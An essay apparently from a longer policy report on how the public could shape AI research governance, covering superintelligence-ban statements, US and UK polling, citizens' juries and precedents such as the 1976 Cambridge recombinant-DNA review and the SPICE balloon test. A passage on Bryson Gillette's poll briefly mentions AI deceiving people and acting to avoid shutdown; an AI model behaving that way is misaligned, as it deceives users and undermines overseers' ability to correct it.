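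The HFEA also has a much easier job than an AI authority would. Human embryos for research come mostly from fertility clinics, which the HFEA licenses, and only a small number of laboratories use them. An AI authority could track large clusters of chips in a similar way, but not everyone with an idea for a better algorithm.

Supporters of the 14-day rule consider a breach morally wrong, but a breach does not endanger people in other countries. Britain could therefore set its own limit without waiting for other countries, which could choose differently. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, a British licensing system would protect British people only if the countries with the largest data centres adopted something similar.

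## What part the public should have

Parliament could settle the rules on embryo research because voters could remove its members at the next election. But elections may be a poor way to express a view on AI. In the United States, 39% of adults trust neither main party to handle it well, as Labow (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Some people therefore want the public to have a more direct say.

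A direct say could mean several things. With a veto, the public could keep a ban in place, or stop a project, until it agreed. With an advisory role, citizens would advise ministers or regulators, who would still decide. If citizens had only a right to an explanation, officials would decide and then give their reasons.

### Veto, advice or explanation

The best-known demand for a veto is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and controllably, and there is "strong public buy-in". More than 70,000 people have signed.

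Under this statement, the public could still refuse a system that scientists agreed was safe. That makes sense if safety is only one of the objections. The statement also mentions people losing their economic role, freedoms and dignity, and even a perfectly obedient superintelligence could cause these losses. Hardin (2026) reported in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* that Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI scientist who signed the statement, wants the public to have "a much stronger say in decisions that will shape our collective future".

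But the statement does not define buy-in. It could mean a good result in an opinion poll, a referendum or a vote in Congress. It might require the agreement of Americans only, or of everyone the technology could affect. It is also unclear whether the public could change its mind after the ban had ended. Another signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, calls the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. This describes the scientific condition well, but not the public one, because the ban would continue if people still said no, even with adequate safety measures in place.

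Other supporters of prohibition give the public less power. Under MIRI's draft agreement, the restrictions would end when researchers had solved the safety problems, and nobody else would vote on it. The ban on superintelligence in the Sanders–Casar bill has no condition for ending. Sanders proposed a veto in an earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which quotes the superintelligence statement. That bill would halt the construction of AI data centres until Congress enacted a list of safeguards, one of which would let affected communities approve or reject each new centre. A local veto suits a building with neighbours, but it would not suit the university group's method for cheaper training, which affects no town more than any other.

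People who want research left free see the least reason to give the public a veto over it. If Polanyi was right that nobody can steer science towards useful results, a national vote would steer it no better than a committee. Supporters of free research would let the public decide through ordinary laws what companies may sell, and researchers would mainly owe the public an explanation of their work.

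Public advice fits best with review, because a reviewer who can attach conditions needs to know which conditions people care about. Some supporters of review go further. Sahoo and colleagues, for instance, propose a veto in which people from affected communities would have an equal say.

An explanation of a decision is more useful if the public knows in advance how the decision should be made. The GETTING-Plurality Research Network's *GETTING-Plurality Public Comment on U.S. AI Safety Institute Guidance* asked for developers to publish, well in advance, clear criteria for releasing, blocking or withdrawing a model. People could then compare a company's decision with the criteria it published. In an emergency, when a minister has hours to stop a model and no time to consult anyone, explaining the decision may be all that is possible.

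### What the polls find

AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Democrats (76%) were more likely than Republicans (54%) to say "too fast". About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

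More Americans want to slow AI development than to stop it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, gave respondents four options for what American AI companies should do. Slowing down was the choice of 47%, while 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In the same poll, 86% supported independent safety standards, even if those standards slowed development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also concluded from its own September poll that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it.

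Opposition is stronger when pollsters ask about superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults alongside its statement. In it, 30% said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. A year later, the firm that ran the poll asked 1,000 registered voters about AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything", and 58% opposed companies building it, according to Mousicos (2026) in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*.

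Campaigners sometimes make these figures sound stronger than they are. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He was counting everyone except the 5% of respondents who wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible. According to the polling firm's report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 64% opposed development under current conditions. The remaining 31% included about 11% who would let companies build superhuman AI through normal business processes, and the rest had mixed or no views.

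In late 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies, surveyed 3,513 people in Britain. Laws and regulations would make 72% more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier, and 88% thought it important that the government or regulators have the power to stop the use of an AI *product* that posed a risk of serious harm. Most of the survey concerned particular uses, such as facial recognition and checking for cancer, so it is weak evidence of people's views on research. YouGov did ask about development in a January 2025 poll for ControlAI, which was then campaigning for a law against AI smarter than humans. In that poll, 60% of British adults favoured outlawing such AI.

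### How the wording changes the answer

The clearest evidence on wording comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely American voters. It asked people to choose between two policies at a time. The temporary ban in these questions would have stopped companies from building anything more powerful than today's AI until research proved it safe.

| Choice or statement | First option, or agree | Second option, or disagree | Not sure |
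|---|---|---|---|
| A ban, or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| A ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control | 82% | 8% | 10% |

Support for the ban fell by 42 percentage points when pollsters changed the alternative. Yet 82% of the same voters agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they could show they controlled it, which sounds much like a ban. That question offered no alternative, and people tend to agree with statements in polls. Campaigners for and against prohibition could each quote an accurate figure from this survey.

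Smaller changes in wording matter less. In April 2023, after the open letter that called for a six-month pause, YouGov asked about the pause in three different ways and found support of 58% to 61%. One version mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, said only that "some" had signed and that others disagreed, and it found 51% in favour and 25% against. The wording may not explain the whole gap, because one of YouGov's versions also gave an opposing view and 60% still supported the pause.

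Even the option to answer "not sure" affects poll results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% chose "too quickly", almost the same share as in AP-NORC's poll. But in Pew's February survey, 16% were not sure, and only 19% thought the pace was right. Many people who tell pollsters that the pace is fine may have no opinion.

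### Research or products?

Few polls cover AI research itself. Eom, Mackey and colleagues surveyed 2,519 American adults between 7 and 16 October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They found that 61% at least somewhat supported "research that involves artificial intelligence". Fewer supported funding it, with 52% in favour of industry funding and 47% in favour of federal funding. About 27% agreed that creating AI was wrong whatever its benefits, while 50% disagreed.

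The Future of Life Institute's poll ended two days before this survey began. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of the institute's respondents wanted an immediate pause in the development of advanced AI until it was proved safe. So within about two weeks, the two polls found majorities both for AI research and for halting some of it.

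The two results are compatible. Eom and colleagues first gave people a description of AI that mentioned self-driving cars, photo apps and medical research. Someone could support using AI to study cancer and still want to stop companies from building a superhuman system. The 2023 questions about a pause were closer to the debate over forbidden research because they were about training more powerful models. But none of these polls covered work like the university group's, which is harmless in itself but might help others build something dangerous.

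The public does not clearly want to make the final decision itself either. In Bryson Gillette's poll, adults most often chose international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations to determine whether and how to develop superhuman AI, with the companies in fourth place. In a Fox News poll, voters split almost evenly over whether the technology industry (28%), state governments (26%) or Congress (24%) should oversee AI. Eom and colleagues asked how much of the policy debate should concern science and how much the public's values, and respondents gave science 57% on average.

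### How a citizens' jury works

A poll records what people think before they have studied a question. In a citizens' jury, a small group studies it first. The details vary, but a good one usually goes like this:

1. A government, company or charity chooses the question and appoints an advisory group, with members from opposing sides, to check the briefing material.
2. The organisers write to thousands of homes chosen at random. From the people who volunteer, they pick a group that matches the population by age, sex, education and other traits.
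3. The jurors, who receive a fee for their time, hear experts and campaigners and question them.
4. They discuss what they have heard in small groups, with facilitators who keep the most confident people from dominating.
5. They write recommendations and vote on them.
6. The sponsor replies in public and explains any recommendation it rejects.

A citizens' assembly works in much the same way but is larger, often with 50 or more members. In a public dialogue, the organisers usually care more about the range of views and the reasons for them than about a verdict.

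A jury on the university group's project could reasonably decide whether the group should go ahead with its largest run, and on what conditions. It could not work out how soon another laboratory would find the same method, since the experts do not know either, but it could say what the group should do if that might happen within a few months.

Several groups of this kind have considered AI since 2023. During the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023, the campaign group Connected by Data brought 11 people to a week of public events in London. They asked for a global body to govern AI, with citizens among its members, and for help for workers whose jobs would change. In Australia, about 30 people spent part of 2023 considering AI in healthcare and made 15 recommendations, including one for a national charter. In early 2024, 60 Belgians met over three weekends to advise on Europe's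 AI policy during Belgium's presidency of the EU Council. The groups wanted rules, education and people in charge of important decisions, and none of them rejected AI.

It is hard to find a law that changed as a result of these panels. The London panel was independent of the summit, so ministers had no duty to answer it. The Belgian panel first met in February 2024, two months after negotiators agreed the main terms of the EU's AI Act.

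Anthropic, an AI company, produced the quickest result. In 2023, it and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a test model to follow them. Anthropic still decided what to do with the model. According to the GETTING-Plurality Research Network, California has taken a step towards making such exercises routine, with a law to keep its state-run deliberation programme going.

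Small groups are also a bad way to count opinions. If 45% of a country supported a ban, a panel of 11 people picked perfectly at random would start with a majority for it about 37% of the time, and a panel of 60 about 18%. A jury is therefore better at finding reasons and conditions than at measuring support, and an organiser who wants to know whether there is "buy-in" would still need a large survey or a vote.

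### Cambridge, 1976

In 1976, Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA experiments that new federal rules classed as moderately risky. Some of the university's own biologists objected, and Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, took up their cause. He warned that scientists might create an incurable disease, "even a monster". In July, after two crowded public hearings, the city council asked for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments, and it later extended the halt.

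The city manager appointed a review board of local residents. Its members included a nurse, a nun who worked in a hospital, a structural engineer, a doctor and a former mayor who sold heating oil. None of them worked on recombinant DNA. They met for about 100 hours over four months, visited laboratories, and held a debate in which scientists on opposing sides questioned each other.

In January 1977, the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead. It accepted the federal rules, which had grown out of the Asilomar meeting, and added its own conditions. Laboratories would have to write safety manuals, train their staff, use specially weakened bacteria for all the riskier work, and put a community representative on their safety committees. A new city committee would oversee them. The council made these conditions law in February and banned the most dangerous class of experiment.

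The board wrote that the pursuit of knowledge could not justify risks to the public "unless an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks". That is close to the buy-in condition in the superintelligence statement, but the Cambridge council, unlike the statement, had named a body to give the answer and set a deadline for it.

The review delayed some experiments by about seven months, but it left the city with a law that covered everyone, while the federal rules applied only to researchers with federal money. In the early 1980s, the council extended the law to commercial production. The biotechnology company Biogen moved in soon afterwards, and many others followed. They might have come anyway to be near Harvard and MIT, but the strict local rules did not keep them out.

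The Cambridge board had an easier task than a jury on AI research would have. The experiments took place in a few buildings in one city, the scientists published almost everything, and the residents were the people most at risk. The board also left out the wider question of whether anyone should alter genes at all. An official chose its members, so a different official might have appointed a board with different views.

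### A hose and a balloon

In 2011, a British project called SPICE planned to fly a balloon one kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk and pump about 150 litres of water up a hose. The water was harmless. The engineers wanted to learn how a much larger balloon would behave, because such a balloon might one day be used to spray reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet.

The research council that funded the test would not let it go ahead until an independent panel had judged it against five criteria. The scientists had to show that they had managed the risks and complied with the law. They also had to explain the test clearly, consider what it might lead to, and find out what the public thought. In June, the panel was largely satisfied on safety and the law but asked for more work on the other three criteria. After more than 50 campaign groups called for the test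 to stop, the council postponed it in September. The project's leader, Matthew Watson, cancelled it in May 2012. He cited the lack of rules for such research and a patent application by two people connected with the project, which raised the suspicion that somebody stood to profit. The laboratory and computer studies continued.

Meanwhile, social scientists had discussed the plan in workshops with about 30 members of the public. Almost all were willing to let the test go ahead, but very few were fully comfortable with the idea of spraying particles to cool the planet. So the campaigners, the missing rules and the patent, rather than the public, stopped SPICE.

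The university group's first trial resembles the balloon, since the only worry is what other people may do with the result. A review like the one for SPICE would have made the group consider this, as well as the experiment's safety, before it started. It might also have uncovered the patent earlier. But like Stanford's review, it would have had no power over a company with its own money.

### Can the public judge?

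Critics doubt the value of opinions from the many people who know little about AI, but in Bryson Gillette's poll, those who knew most about what AI can do seemed the most worried: 79% of them considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who knew least. However, the test of knowledge partly measured worry, because respondents earned points for saying that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid a shutdown. People who work in AI leaned the other way, with 52% supporting unrestricted development.

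The Cambridge board is a better reply, because it started with no expertise and ended with conditions specific enough for a laboratory to follow. Likewise, we expect members of a criminal jury to listen to the pathologists who testify, not to be pathologists themselves. This defence covers juries but not polls, which give people a paragraph of explanation at most.

Whoever organises a jury can influence its conclusions by choosing the question, the briefing and the witnesses. If an AI company asks how its chatbot should behave, for example, the participants may never discuss whether the company should build a more powerful one. Organisers can limit this influence by including critics in an advisory group and letting jurors call their own witnesses, but jurors can change the question only if the organisers let them.

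Campaigns are a bigger problem for open consultations, which anyone can answer. In 2012, Britain's embryo regulator, the HFEA, asked the public about mitochondrial donation, which uses part of another woman's egg to prevent an inherited disease. More people opposed the technique than supported it in the open online questionnaire, but most people in the workshops and the representative survey were broadly in favour. The regulator gave more weight to the workshops and survey, and in 2015 the Commons voted by 382 to 128 to allow the technique under licence. Picking people at random makes it hard for a campaign to fill the group with its supporters. It also lets officials dismiss the objectors who care most, and some of them complained that this had happened.

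Delay does more harm in AI than it did in Cambridge. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability tenfold a year, that capability would need less than a third as much computation by the end of a six-month consultation (√10 ≈ 3.2). Nobody could run a consultation for every experiment. A government could instead ask a standing panel about general rules, such as when a cheaper training method should be shared with other laboratories before the public, and let reviewers apply the answers. A standing panel would also have helped the Belgians, who started too late to affect the law.

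Secrecy is a harder problem. A jury needs to see the evidence, and Anthropic would not give even a parliamentary committee the full METR report. Courts have partly solved this problem. In 2014, an English jury heard much of a terrorism trial in closed session and had to keep the evidence secret afterwards. A few vetted citizens could review AI research in the same way. But the rest of the public would have to trust them, much as it now has to trust officials, and a public veto would mean little if voters could not learn what they were voting on. On the most secret questions, the public could still say how much risk it would accept, and experts with access to the evidence could judge whether a project exceeded that limit.

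### Bans, permissions or conditions

When people have studied a line of research and talked it over, they have usually allowed it with conditions. They did so in Cambridge, in the SPICE workshops and in the workshops on mitochondrial donation. In 2023, about 70 members of the British public discussed the 14-day rule on embryo research, and many were open to a longer limit if strict controls remained.

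Swiss citizens can force a national vote, so Switzerland shows what happens when voters have a real veto. In 1998, 67% rejected a proposal to ban genetically modified animals and the release of modified organisms into the environment. In 2005, 56% approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops commercially. The moratorium still allowed research, and parliament has extended it ever since. In 2022, 79% rejected a ban on experiments on animals and people. The government opposed all three proposals, so voters were not simply following its advice when they refused to ban research but agreed to keep a product off the market.

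One exception was Britain's national debate on genetically modified crops in 2003, when small groups of people spent two weeks learning about the subject and many of their concerns hardened. Those crops offered shoppers few obvious benefits, whereas patients could hope to gain from embryo research. People's views of AI research may depend on whether they expect it to cure their diseases or take their jobs.

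A jury on superintelligence might not follow the usual pattern. In Cambridge, the worst outcomes seemed remote enough for safety manuals and weakened bacteria to be a sensible response, but MIRI argues that no condition a jury could write would make superintelligence safe with today's methods. The question put to jurors also matters, because if they are asked how research should proceed, they have little opportunity to say that it shouldn't. To test MIRI's case fairly, the organisers would have to offer a ban as a possible answer and call both people from MIRI and its critics as witnesses.
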